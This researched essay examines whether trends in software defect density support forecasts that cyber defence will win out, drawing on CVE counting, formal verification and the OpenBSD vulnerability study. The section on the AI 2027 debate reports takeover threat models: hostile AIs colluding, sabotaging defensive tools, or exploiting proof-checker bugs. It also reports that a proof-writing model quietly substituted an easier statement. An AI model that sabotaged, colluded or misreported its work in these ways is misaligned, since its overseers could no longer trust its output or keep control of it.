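# Software defect density trends as evidence for forecasts of cyber attack and defence

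## Defects, vulnerabilities and lines of code: the terms and the basic arithmetic

Defect density is the number of known faults in a piece of software divided by the size of its code, usually in thousands of lines. Software engineers have long used it as a rough measure of quality, and security researchers later applied it to the subset of faults that attackers can exploit. In arguments about artificial intelligence, some writers hold that defect density has fallen for decades and that this favours defenders of computer systems over attackers in the long run. The claim came up in the debate over AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025. The relevant data range from a 1998 operating system to searches by AI systems in 2026, and almost no two datasets count the same thing.

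### Faults and vulnerabilities

A defect is any fault in a program, such as one that makes a word processor crash when it opens an empty file. A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker could use to break a system's security, such as one that makes a login page accept any password longer than 256 characters.

Whether software has a vulnerability depends on its owner's security policy as well as its code. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", and policies differ between owners. Spring's example is a DNS server, a machine that turns website names into numerical addresses. Answering queries from anyone on the internet is acceptable if the owner runs the server as a public service, but it is a vulnerability if the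 owner meant the server for one office, even though the code is identical.

Vulnerabilities are a small share of all defects, but nobody has settled how small. Geer (2019), in *Curves of Error*, multiplied 40 flaws per thousand lines by 100 billion lines of code to get 4 billion new flaws a year, and found two schools of thought on what fraction of flaws create vulnerabilities. The figure of 40 is also uncertain. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, cite a claim that well-written code has 3 to 6 defects per thousand lines, roughly a tenth of Geer's number.

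KLOC usually means a thousand lines of code, and MLOC a million. Because vulnerabilities are rare, their density is often given per MLOC (5 per MLOC is 0.005 per KLOC). A fall in defect density implies the same percentage fall in vulnerability density only if the fraction of defects that matter for security stays constant.

### The public catalogue

Most counts of vulnerabilities start from a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, whose entries are known as CVEs and have identifiers such as CVE-2014-0160. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) can issue entries, and many of them make the software in question. The OpenJS Foundation, for instance, issues the CVEs for Node.js, one of its member projects, which runs JavaScript on servers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA whose remit fits best gets the first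 chance to issue an entry, and that is often the supplier. A company can therefore considerably influence the number of entries against its own products.

Under the same rules, CNAs should consider whether two flaws can be fixed independently when deciding whether to count them as one vulnerability. If one error can do harm only through another, the two count as one. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a September discussion of entries that put several distinct vulnerabilities under one identifier, so fifty flaws might appear as fifty entries or as five. The minutes also record a plan to replace "should" with "must" in the relevant rules.

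The US National Vulnerability Database, run by the US standards agency NIST, lists every CVE and adds details such as a severity score and the affected products. Until April 2026, NIST aimed to add these details to every entry. Since 15 April, it has added them only to entries it ranks as priorities (NIST, 2026). An analyst who uses the product lists to find the flaws in one program may now miss some.

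### How people find them, and what they miss

Static analysis is the automated inspection of source code without running it. A tool might raise an alert wherever a program copies text into a fixed-size space without checking the length. Many alerts are false, for example because an earlier step has already shortened the text to fit.

Fuzzing tests a running program by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for crashes. Someone testing a PDF reader, for example, would give it damaged PDF files. The crashes can be hard to interpret, because some don't affect security and two different inputs may trigger the same flaw. Spring points out that if a fuzzer runs for 300 hours and finds nothing, this gives little basis for any belief about how many vulnerabilities remain.

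The remaining vulnerabilities are latent, meaning that they are present in released code but nobody has yet reported them. *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (Schneier, 2014) defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that nobody has published, so users have no protection against it. Its example is Stuxnet, a US and Israeli cyberweapon that used four zero-days. If an attacker finds a flaw and keeps it secret, the flaw does not appear in the catalogue and is not counted in any density figure.

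### Dense or sparse?

Whether finding and fixing vulnerabilities helps depends on how many there are. Rescorla (2004), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, observed that talented people were spending a lot of time looking for them and set out to measure what this achieved. Schneier gave the question its now familiar form when discussing whether the US government should disclose the flaws it discovers or keep them for attack. If vulnerabilities are sparse, fixing one takes it away from everyone who could use it to attack. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, so fixing those the Americans find barely hinders anyone who holds those the Chinese find. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, gives the example that removing one vulnerability from six is a real improvement, while removing one from six thousand has no detectable effect.

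Schneier thought that vulnerabilities are plentiful but that some are much easier to find than others, and that different people tend to find the same ones at about the same time, so disclosure still helps. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) argues instead that intense searching can make vulnerabilities sparse in a particular program, but that the world has an enormous amount of code and it changes fast.

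Spring made the strongest claim, that there are always more vulnerabilities to find. He relies on Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. A procedure that could label every state of every program as secure or vulnerable would also have to establish which states the program reaches, and therefore whether it stops, so no such procedure can exist. Spring infers that measuring defect density does not answer a well-formed question.

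The proof does not seem to support that last step. It rules out a universal method of listing vulnerabilities, but it does not determine how many any given program has, and Spring grants that specialised tools can prove particular properties of particular systems. Under a fixed policy, a small program may have no vulnerabilities, and a large one may have ten or ten thousand. His argument still supports a practical warning that, for software of ordinary size, nobody can check a count of remaining vulnerabilities against a complete list.

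### Reported density and true density

The Security Practices Evaluation Framework's *Vulnerability Density* defines its subject as total vulnerabilities divided by thousands of source lines at a point in time. Taken literally, that is the true density, which nobody observes. What researchers can compute is the reported density, from the vulnerabilities that someone has found and published. A simple identity links the two:

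reported density = true density × share found

It holds by definition, since (found ÷ lines) equals (present ÷ lines) × (found ÷ present). If 10 million lines of code hold 1,000 vulnerabilities and searchers find 50, the true density is 100 per MLOC, the share found is 5%, and the reported density is 5 per MLOC. If the code then doubles in size at the same true density, while discovery effort (the labour, skill, tools and computing used in the search) stays fixed, searchers might again find 50. This is plausible if, for example, reviewers have time to read only a million lines and notice half of the vulnerabilities in them. The table compares this case with two others and ignores repairs for simplicity.

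| Case | Lines (millions) | Present | True density per MLOC | Found | Share found | Reported density per MLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 5% | 5 |
| Code doubles, effort fixed | 20 | 2,000 | 100 | 50 | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| Code twice as clean, search twice as thorough | 10 | 500 | 50 | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Same code, search ten times as productive | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 50% | 50 |

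When the code doubles, reported density halves, but true density is unchanged and the number of latent vulnerabilities rises from 950 to 1,950. In the third row, true density falls while reported density stays flat. In the fourth, a better search raises the reported density of unchanged code tenfold. The trend in reported density matches the trend in true density only while the share of vulnerabilities found stays constant.

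The share also changes with time. People have had less time to find faults in code released last year than in code from 2010, so newer code looks less faulty than it is. Statisticians call this right censoring. To correct for it, Ozment and Schechter counted only the vulnerabilities found within four years of each release.

Geer suggested measuring the share directly with a method that biologists use to count frogs in a pond. For example, they might catch 41 frogs, mark them and release them, then catch 62 a week later and find six marked. If the same fraction of the whole pond is marked, the pond holds about 41 × 62 ÷ 6, or 424 frogs (a correction for small samples lowers this to 377). With software, two teams would search the same program independently, and the overlap between their lists would indicate how much both had missed.

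A variant of this method removes the caught frogs from the pond. If a first hunt catches 78 and a second hunt of the same length catches 57, and each hunt takes the same fraction of the frogs still there, the pond began with 78² ÷ (78 − 57), or about 290 frogs. Security patching resembles this variant because each patch removes flaws from the software. As Geer noted, a flow of patches that never slows would suggest that flaws are too dense for patching to reduce their number noticeably.

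Both methods rely on assumptions that do not hold for software. The first assumes that every vulnerability is equally easy to find, but vulnerabilities range from trivial to nearly impossible to find, and searchers differ widely in skill. When two teams search in similar ways, their lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. The second assumes that each search involves equal effort. Ozment and Schechter point out that vulnerability reports do not include how many people examined the software, for how long, or how skilled they were. Without that information, a decline in reported vulnerabilities could mean that fewer remain or that people are searching less.

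### The trouble with counting lines

The denominator of defect density, lines of code, can be counted in physical or logical lines. A physical line ends where the programmer pressed the return key, while a logical line is one complete instruction, which may fill one physical line or four. *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software* (El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 2000) lists earlier recommendations for the best size of a software component: 225 lines in one study, 83 statements in another, and 25 to 80 "executable" lines in a third. Comparing these figures requires a conversion rate, which varies by language and by programmer.

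Comments, the notes that programmers leave for one another, raise the same difficulty. If 2 million of the 10 million lines in the example are comments, excluding them increases the reported density from 5 to 6.25 per MLOC. Generated code is produced by a tool, such as one that turns the description of a file format into thousands of repetitive lines. It adds to the line count and may have a quite different fault rate from handwritten code. Bundled libraries, which are other people's software shipped inside a product, can distort the figure further. If a product has 2 million lines of its own and 8 million lines of libraries, an analyst who counts only the flaws in the product's own code but divides by all 10 million lines reports a fifth of the right density.

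Ozment and Schechter are unusually frank about such choices. They removed comments and kept only C files. Their comparison tool treated renamed files as new, so some old code was counted as new. When an outside supplier bundled several secret fixes, they had to count the bundle as one vulnerability, and they warn that this may make the system look more secure than it was.

A crude rule distorts a trend only slightly if the analyst applies it every year and the make-up of the code stays the same. The second condition is harder to meet, particularly once AI adds to the volume of code.

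### A ratio against its own denominator

Dividing by size also causes a problem when fault density is compared with size. From the 1980s onwards, several studies found more faults per line in small components than in larger ones, and some concluded that programmers should avoid writing small components. El-Emam and colleagues traced the pattern to the arithmetic of dividing by size. If every component has two faults, whatever its length, a component of 100 lines has 20 faults per KLOC and one of 1,000 lines has 2. Density then falls steeply as size increases, even though size does not affect the number of faults.

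The effect can be large. El-Emam and colleagues quote a formula from the petrologist Felix Chayes for the correlation between a ratio X₁/X₂ and its denominator X₂ when the two quantities are unrelated:

r ≈ −μ₁σ₂ ÷ √(μ₁²σ₂² + μ₂²σ₁²)

Here μ is the mean of each quantity and σ its standard deviation. If σ/μ is the same for faults and size, r is about −0.71, which most researchers would consider a strong finding. El-Emam and colleagues showed how absurd this reading can get by dividing lung cancer deaths by packs of cigarettes smoked per day. Deaths rise with smoking, but deaths per pack are highest among the lightest smokers and lowest at about three quarters of a pack, which would wrongly make that look like the healthiest amount to smoke.

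El-Emam and colleagues also cite a 1997 simulation by Jarrett Rosenberg, in which fault density correlated negatively with size regardless of how faults were related to size. This does not hold in general. As El-Emam and colleagues go on to note, if faults grow exactly in proportion to size, density is constant and the correlation disappears. Malaiya (2020), in *Module Size & Defect Density*, raises a different objection. If faults are assumed to be independent of size, density really does fall as size grows, so the downward slope describes such data correctly. He is right about the slope, but it is not evidence that larger components are better made.

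The same point applies to trends. Most software grows from year to year, so a plot of density against time is close to a plot of density against size. If the yearly number of reports depends on how many people are looking, and hardly at all on how much code there is, reported density must fall as the code grows. The doubling example above shows this artefact over time.

### Four ways a trend can mislead

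The detection tool may change, and a new one may find kinds of fault that the old one missed or no longer raise alerts that the old one raised. The number of people or the amount of computing used in the search may change from year to year. The sample may be selective, and if it contains only projects that lasted or were maintained, applying the result to all software is survivorship bias. Organisations may also change which known flaws they publish, or how many they put into one entry.

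## The trend line used in the debate over AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027. In one ending, the United States slows down to make its AI safe, and the result is close to utopia. In the other, the United States races China, and an AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

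Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, disputed the fatal ending that July in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025). He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He thinks people could blunt a biological attack with air filtering, rapid detection of new viruses and similar measures. These measures fail if Consensus-1 can hack the systems that run them, so he also needs to show that defenders can secure their computers.

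He thinks the "endgame" of cybersecurity is "very defense-favoring". As one way to see this, he suggests extrapolating the trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, which he plots over time. The trend line comes from a survey by Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. The line assumes that programmers use "top-quality security techniques".

### What rests on the line

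The argument has five steps:

1. Among programmers who use the best techniques, bugs per thousand lines have fallen for a long time and will keep falling.
2. Developers are getting better at isolating code. Sandboxing, for example, confines a program so that a bug in it cannot reach the user's other files, and this reduces the amount of code that everyone has to trust.
3. AI agents that find bugs, or prove that code is free of them, become available to everyone and not only to attackers.
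4. Developers run these agents on every change and fix all the bugs before they release the code.
5. Attackers with equally good agents then find nothing to exploit in the systems that matter most.

Only the claim about bug rates uses the trend. Isolation would help even if bug rates had been flat for forty years, and an agent good enough to clear a program of bugs could do so whatever the program's defect density was in 1995. The trend could give step 4 some indirect support, as evidence that developers use better tools to write cleaner code. But it covers only developers who used the best techniques, so it provides little evidence about other developers' habits.

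Isolation and lower bug rates do reinforce each other, because the expected number of faults is density multiplied by size. At 0.1 faults per KLOC, a system of 10 million lines has about 1,000 faults. If an attacker has to break through a core of only 10,000 lines, that core has about one fault at the same density. Shrinking the critical code a thousandfold therefore reduces its expected faults as much as a thousandfold fall in density would, and developers can do it without waiting for density to fall.

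Step 4 is hard because developers would need to know when they had finished. *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* (Saxe, 2026) cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's comparison of searching for bugs to fishing in a murky lake. If an angler stops catching fish, the lake may be empty, or the angler may need a net instead of a rod. Similarly, an attacker with a different tool might find bugs that the developers missed. A mathematical proof avoids this problem, but only for the properties that someone thought to state.

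Buterin makes three exceptions of his own. In the short term, he expects that a superintelligent bug-finder would find many bugs if the attacker alone had it. In the long term, he expects bugs to survive where the main difficulty is working out what people want the program to do. He expects the same where security is not critical, because companies will use better tools to write more code or cut their budgets. He says neither long-term exception covers an attack on "the thing keeping us alive".

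The exception for human intentions is probably wider than he allows. Saxe imagines a database of patient records that only doctors with US citizenship may read. If the program also admits nurse practitioners, and nobody has written the rule down, searching the code alone cannot reveal the mistake. Spring's DNS server example raises the same problem. Medical systems are a fair example of systems that keep people alive.

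Buterin also has a fallback argument that does not depend on data. AI 2027 assumes 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they cannot produce code without such flaws, he argues, then superintelligence is much weaker than in the scenario. This is a good argument that such code is possible, but it does not establish that the copies would be working for the defenders.

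He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most experts in the field and calls his arguments speculative. He asks readers not to act as though his arguments or the details of AI 2027 were nearly certain.

### Where the data could have come from

The essay's text does not name the projects behind the line, define a bug or explain how the survey chose its figures, so the data points could be measurements, rules of thumb or a mixture. Buterin has used such research more than once. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports his prediction that bugs will stop being unavoidable in the 2030s and refers to research on defects that he did with ChatGPT.

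A survey of this kind could have drawn on several well-known figures. Ozment and Schechter cite the software researcher Les Hatton's estimate of 3 to 6 defects per KLOC for well-written code. Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete* (2004) gives an industry average of 1 to 25 errors per KLOC of delivered software. Density could halve from 6 to 3 and still be within that range.

Much lower figures come from a method called Cleanroom, which Harlan Mills developed at IBM. Programmers check their code by mathematical reasoning without running it, and a separate team tests it. McConnell credits the method with rates as low as 0.1 errors per KLOC in released products. The testers choose inputs at random, in the proportions they expect from ordinary users. This is a sensible way to find the faults that users will meet, but attackers look for inputs that ordinary users never send.

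The Space Shuttle's flight software had an even lower defect density. Charles Fishman's article *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996) reports that the last three versions, each 420,000 lines long, had one error each, or about 0.0024 per KLOC. McConnell cites the same article for zero defects in 500,000 lines, so a survey could report either figure. The software group's budget was $35 million a year, or about $83 per line. The errors counted were failures to meet NASA's requirements, so their number is little evidence of how well the software would have resisted an attacker.

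seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), does not have a density in the same sense. In 2009 its developers proved mathematically that the code meets its specification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the cost as 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. A survey might record this as zero bugs, but the proof rules out only departures from the written specification, and it took the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code on trust.

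| Software | Faults per KLOC | What the figure covers | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-written code (Hatton) | 3 to 6 | Defects of any kind | Not given |
| Industry average (McConnell) | 1 to 25 | Errors in delivered software | Not given |
| Best Cleanroom projects | 0.1 | Errors in released products | Not given |
| Space Shuttle | about 0.002 | Errors in a version of 420,000 lines | About $83 a year |
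| seL4 | 0, by proof | Departures from the specification in 8,700 lines | Half a person-day for the proof |

A line through these figures would fall from several faults per KLOC to none, but most of the fall would come from moving from ordinary commercial products to a spacecraft and then to a very small kernel. The last point also involves a change of method, to proof. An exponential trend approaches zero without reaching it, whereas a proof removes a whole class of faults at once and may leave others untouched.

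### Best practice and the software people use

Buterin's line is for software written with top-quality techniques, so it shows what the best teams achieve. Suppose the best team in each decade has a tenth of the defect density of the best team in the decade before, while everyone else keeps releasing software with 5 defects per KLOC. The line would fall steeply, but almost all the software in use would still have 5 defects per KLOC.

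Buterin could reply that his argument is about critical systems, so the relevant evidence is software built with the best techniques. This would be persuasive if critical systems were built that way. But Kleppmann wrote in December 2025 that engineers rarely used formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and proving what software does), even for medical devices and aircraft. He guessed that a few hundred people in the world knew how to write such proofs.

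According to Klein (2017), verification was also expensive and hard to extend to larger systems, although verifying seL4 cost less than full high-assurance certification would have. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts CompCert's proofs at eight times the length of the compiler. At seL4's rate, proving 10 million lines correct would take about 23,000 person-years.

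AI has since changed this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and the verification firm Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs are 180 million lines long (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or 900 times the length of seL4's. Because they concern the compiled code, they do not depend on the compiler being correct. However, they are narrower than seL4's proof, since a library can have the security properties and still compute a wrong answer.

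This is much better evidence for Buterin's conclusion than his trend line. It bears directly on steps 3 and 4, and it came from a sharp fall in the cost of proofs, which no one could have predicted from a chart of past defect densities.

It also does not fully close the gap between the frontier and ordinary software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that even when developers produce verified code, others may not adopt it. AI can make proofs easier to produce, but organisations may still be slow to replace their existing software. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) says he thinks AI has already brought formal verification into the mainstream, but hearing that a system is formally verified still does not give him much confidence that it is correct.

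### Buterin's second chart

Buterin returned to the subject in May 2026, when AI models had become far better at finding vulnerabilities and many people had concluded that secure code would become impossible. *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* (Inabinet, 2026) quotes his reply: "I have a much more optimistic take".

Buterin's essay *A shallow dive into formal verification* (2026) presents AI bug-finding as a severe but temporary problem, after which defenders will be better off than before. He cites Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which holds that defects are finite. He bases his optimism on a chart of vulnerabilities over time, and attributes a decades-long decline in them to several causes, including better programming languages, sandboxing, improved testing and a growing stock of audited libraries. In his view, AI-assisted verification speeds up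 this older trend.

The 2026 chart cannot directly confirm the 2025 line, because the 2025 line showed bugs of every kind per thousand lines of code in the best projects, while the 2026 chart covers only vulnerabilities. The yearly total of published CVEs has also been rising, so any decline must be in a narrower measure, such as vulnerabilities per line or per product. Both of those measures depend on how hard people were looking for vulnerabilities.

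His forecast for software is more careful than the chart suggests. He expects that, by default, AI will produce a lot of hasty code and the number of bugs will rise. He thinks software will split into a small secure core and a large insecure edge, which will run in sandboxes with as few permissions as possible. The core would include Ethereum, at least part of the operating system's kernel and, he hopes, some hardware. If he is right, the average defect density of the world's software could rise for years while the core becomes safer. A falling average would not show that he was right either, since the core might not have improved.

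Buterin also acknowledges that verified software can fail. In 2011, researchers found that CompCert could generate an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available to it. The proof's reasoning was sound, but it relied on a description of the PowerPC processor that set no limit on the number's size. In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux, a partly verified cryptography library, produced different keys and signatures from the same input on different machines. The developers had not completed the proofs for the part that contained the faulty code.

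He concludes that, in general, a proof can compare a program with a written statement, but not with what people want, which nobody can write down in full. This seems to weaken his claim a year earlier that the problem does not arise for critical systems. He proposes stating the same intention in many different ways and having a computer check that the statements agree. For example, engineers could write one version of a program for speed and another for readability, then prove that the two behave identically. This should catch many mistakes, although he admits that even ten equivalent programs might share one fatal flaw.

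Code without bugs can also become insecure if someone breaks the mathematics it depends on. One of Buterin's examples is the STARK, a kind of cryptographic proof that a program turned a given input into a given output. Developers would like to verify that whenever the software accepts a STARK, either the output is right or someone has broken the hash function (a mathematical scrambling procedure) on which the system relies. In October 2026 Buterin warned that AI could weaken the cryptography protecting digital assets and private messages, as Ishtiaque (2026) reported in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*. If AI weakened the hash function, a verified program could become insecure even though its code had not changed and its defect density was still zero.

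### Who would hold the defensive AI

Most public replies to the 2025 essay were not about the chart of bug rates. Kokotajlo copied the essay to the forum LessWrong, where none of the 53 comments discusses the chart. The main dispute is about step 3, in particular whether defenders would have AI that was both strong enough and on their side.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers that in his scenario the leading AI companies absorb, join or crush their rivals during 2028, leaving no independent and trustworthy AI to build the defences. He fears that a lag of even six months behind the leader would be fatal. He also doubts that secure computers would be enough, because even if France's power grid could withstand a superintelligent hacker, France would still have to defeat an army of robots built in the United States and China.

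Tom Davidson was less worried about the lag, since rolling out physical infrastructure takes years anyway. Lukas Finnveden objected that several competing AIs might not help, because if all were hostile to human interests, they could cooperate against people and share the gains. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that defences would arrive in time even where they were possible, and asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the psychosis that other AIs cause.

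Abram Demski's objection bears most directly on software. In AI 2027 the best AIs are all allied, so the defensive technology would have to come from the systems that people need defending against. Those systems could produce poor versions or none at all. Davidson replied that this would be risky for the AIs, because a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and compare them with a list drawn up by human experts. If the AI had missed a great idea, that would be some evidence against it. Kokotajlo thought people would not be able to tell bad faith from an honest difference in priorities.

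Formal verification partly answers Demski, and it does not depend on catching the AI doing something wrong. Someone who receives a program with a proof need not trust whoever wrote either one, provided that the proof-checker works and the statement proved is the right one. In the same discussion, Thane Ruthenis responded to a proposal about making deals with AIs by arguing that even mathematically verifiable tools from a superintelligence would be unsafe, because the superintelligence would exploit bugs in the proof-checker or lead people to misunderstand what the tools do.

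The proof-checker seems easier to secure, since it can be small and people can test it before any such AI exists. Misunderstanding the statement is harder to rule out, and even an AI far short of superintelligence can cause trouble there. Buterin mentions that Leanstral, a fairly small model he uses to write proofs, once replaced the statement he had asked it to prove with an easier one.

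## OpenBSD: one body of code followed from 1998 to 2026

The figures that may lie behind Buterin's trend line come from different programs, written by different people with widely differing budgets. A researcher can avoid comparing unlike programs by taking the code in one release, ignoring everything added later, and checking whether people find vulnerabilities in it less often over time. The most careful study of this kind examines OpenBSD, a free operating system that split from NetBSD in 1996. Its developers have long made security their top priority.

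### Four systems without a clear decline

The study replied to Rescorla, who asked whether the supply of vulnerabilities shrinks as people find and fix them. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, the forerunner of the National Vulnerability Database, to examine four releases: Windows NT 4.0 (111 vulnerabilities), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). Rescorla counted the vulnerabilities found in each quarter after release, then fitted a straight line and a decaying exponential curve to the counts. No fit showed a significant trend, and the exponential fit failed for Windows because the counts were too irregular. A separate trend test showed a fall only at the very end of each series, and he did not trust that result because he thought too much data was missing there.

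Ozment and Schechter describe his result slightly differently. They say he found no convincing fall in three of the four systems, and that the fourth, Red Hat 6.2, showed one but had confounding factors.

He also grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which they entered the software. Of the four groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. When he pooled all 1,391 vulnerabilities, the numbers fell with age, with a half-life of about two and a half years. The pooled data exaggerate any decline, however, because a program released in 2000 cannot contribute a five-year-old vulnerability to records that stop in 2003. The decline was slightly slower for severe vulnerabilities alone.

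If finding vulnerabilities hardly reduces the number left, publishing one mainly gives attackers something new to use. Rescorla therefore suggested putting somewhat less effort into finding vulnerabilities and more into recovering from them. He admitted that his data were poor. ICAT did not record when a flaw entered the code, so he used the release date of the earliest version listed as affected. People who report flaws often check only recent versions, which makes old flaws seem newer than they are.

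### Dating 140 vulnerabilities by hand

Ozment and Schechter set out to establish accurate dates. They chose OpenBSD partly because anyone can inspect every change to its source code, and partly because it was a favourable case for finding a decline in vulnerabilities. They reasoned that if OpenBSD's careful developers had not slowed the flow of vulnerabilities, less careful developers presumably had not either. A decline in OpenBSD, however, is weak evidence of a decline elsewhere.

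The study's baseline is release 2.3, of 19 May 1998. Before release 2.2, the developers had audited the code extensively and repaired numerous vulnerabilities without reporting them, so many of the easiest to find were probably gone before the count began. The study covers 15 releases, about six months apart, and ends on 17 November 2005, seven and a half years after the baseline.

For each vulnerability in OpenBSD's own records and four public databases, Ozment and Schechter read back through old versions of the source to find the first release containing the faulty code. They used that release's date as the vulnerability's birth date, choosing the earliest candidate if they had any doubt. Its death date was the day someone first reported it or first tried to repair it, whichever came sooner. If people found several closely related flaws within a few days, they counted them as one, because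 their statistical methods require independent events.

This left 140 vulnerabilities, of which 87 (62%) were already in the baseline. The old code was also most of the system, so this doesn't necessarily mean that it was unusually bad. At least 61% of the lines in the last release had not changed since 1998. The true figure is probably higher, because the comparison tool counted a line as new after changes as trivial as renaming a variable.

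Half of the 87 took at least 2.6 years to be found. This median is a lower bound, because any baseline vulnerability still undiscovered in 2005 had already survived for seven and a half years and would raise it. The study also compared the first four releases, using only vulnerabilities found within six years of each. The median lifetimes were 878, 1,288, 445 and 645 days. They show no trend, and the shortest is based on only five vulnerabilities.

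### Why the newest code looked cleanest

Ozment and Schechter also calculated a density for each release by dividing the number of vulnerabilities it introduced by the number of lines it added or changed. The last two rows below combine their figures for several releases.

| Release | Lines added or changed (millions) | Found within four years | Found by November 2005 | Density per MLOC after four years | Density per MLOC in November 2005 |
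|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (baseline) | 10.14 | 59 | 87 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| 2.4 | 0.42 | 9 | 14 | 21.4 | 33.0 |
| 2.5 | 0.28 | 4 | 6 | 14.3 | 21.8 |
| 2.6 | 1.05 | 8 | 9 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| 2.7 | 0.77 | 6 | 7 | 7.8 | 9.1 |
| 2.8 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.9 | 2.23 | 4 | 4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3.0 | 0.63 | 5 | 5 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 3.1 to 3.3 | 1.46 | – | 6 | – | 4.1 |
| 3.4 to 3.7 | 3.92 | – | 2 | – | 0.5 |

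Density in the last column falls 98% in about six years, from 33 per MLOC in release 2.4 to 0.5 in the final four releases. Right censoring alone would produce a fall even if every release were equally faulty, because people had had seven years to search the code of release 2.4 and only about six months to search that of 3.7.

The four-year window gives each release the same amount of time but excludes every release after 3.0. The remaining densities still tend to fall, but the seven releases after the baseline have only 36 vulnerabilities between them, and the extreme values have other explanations. Release 2.4 added the encryption library OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys, which together account for five of its 14 vulnerabilities. Security code of this kind attracts people who look for vulnerabilities. The figure for 2.9 is too low because renamed files inflated its count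 of new lines. The table does not show that OpenBSD's programmers were writing cleaner code by the end, and Ozment and Schechter do not claim that they were.

Counts over equal windows are also incomplete. In the baseline, people found 59 vulnerabilities in the first four years and 28 more in the next three and a half, so a four-year count misses about a third of those known by 2005.

A more basic problem with both density columns is that they divide by lines of code, which makes most sense if more lines bring more vulnerabilities. Across the eight releases with four years of data, the rank correlation between lines and vulnerabilities was 0.53, with a p-value of 0.18. That result does not rule out the absence of any relationship, though eight releases may be too few to reveal one.

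Over the whole study, the density of reported vulnerabilities was about 6.6 per MLOC, or 0.0066 per KLOC. If Hatton's 3 to 6 defects per KLOC applied to OpenBSD, there was one reported vulnerability for every 450 to 900 defects, so a count of ordinary bugs may be a poor measure of security.

### Did the reports slow down?

The study's main result is that reports of the 87 baseline vulnerabilities declined. Nobody could add to these vulnerabilities after May 1998, so a steady search should eventually have turned up fewer. Ozment and Schechter counted 58 reports in the first half of the study period and 28 in the second. (These add up to 86, and Ozment and Schechter do not explain the missing one.) The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. When they split the same reports into eight periods, the intervals were so wide that almost any curve would fit.

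They then applied the Laplace test, which Rescorla had also used. Suppose that reports arrive at random but at a constant average rate. They should then be scattered evenly over the study, and the average report should fall near the midpoint. The test measures how far the average is from the midpoint, relative to how far chance alone would usually move it:

U = (average time of report − T/2) ÷ (T/√(12n))

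Here T is the length of the study and n is the number of reports. A negative U means that reports came disproportionately early. If the rate were constant, U would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

The totals for the two halves are enough for a rough check. If the reports were evenly spread within each half, the average report came 41% of the way through the study, which gives U ≈ −2.8 for n = 86. Ozment and Schechter used the exact dates and found evidence of a decline by the end of the fourth year and a statistically significant decline by the end of the sixth.

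The decline was far from smooth. The numbers of baseline vulnerabilities fixed between successive releases were 5, 11, 6, 5, 12, 12, 4, 3, 8, 6, 2, 2, 7, 3 and 1. The year with the most fixes began about two years after the baseline's release. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) identified a related pattern in popular software, which it calls the honeymoon effect. The first zero-day takes considerably longer to appear after release than the second takes to follow the first. This may be because people searching for vulnerabilities need time to learn a program. If so, the first quiet months after a release are poor evidence that it is secure, and a curve that can only fall will not fit them.

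As with any count of reports, the fall could also reflect less searching. The study's design reduces this problem a little, because most of the baseline code was still part of the current release in 2005. Interest in an old release usually fades as its users move on, but here anyone searching the new system was also searching the old code. Interest in OpenBSD as a whole could still have changed, and nobody had measured it.

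The count may also err in the other direction. OpenBSD's developers added defences such as randomised memory allocation, which make some vulnerabilities harder to exploit without removing them. The count does not reflect this added difficulty for attackers.

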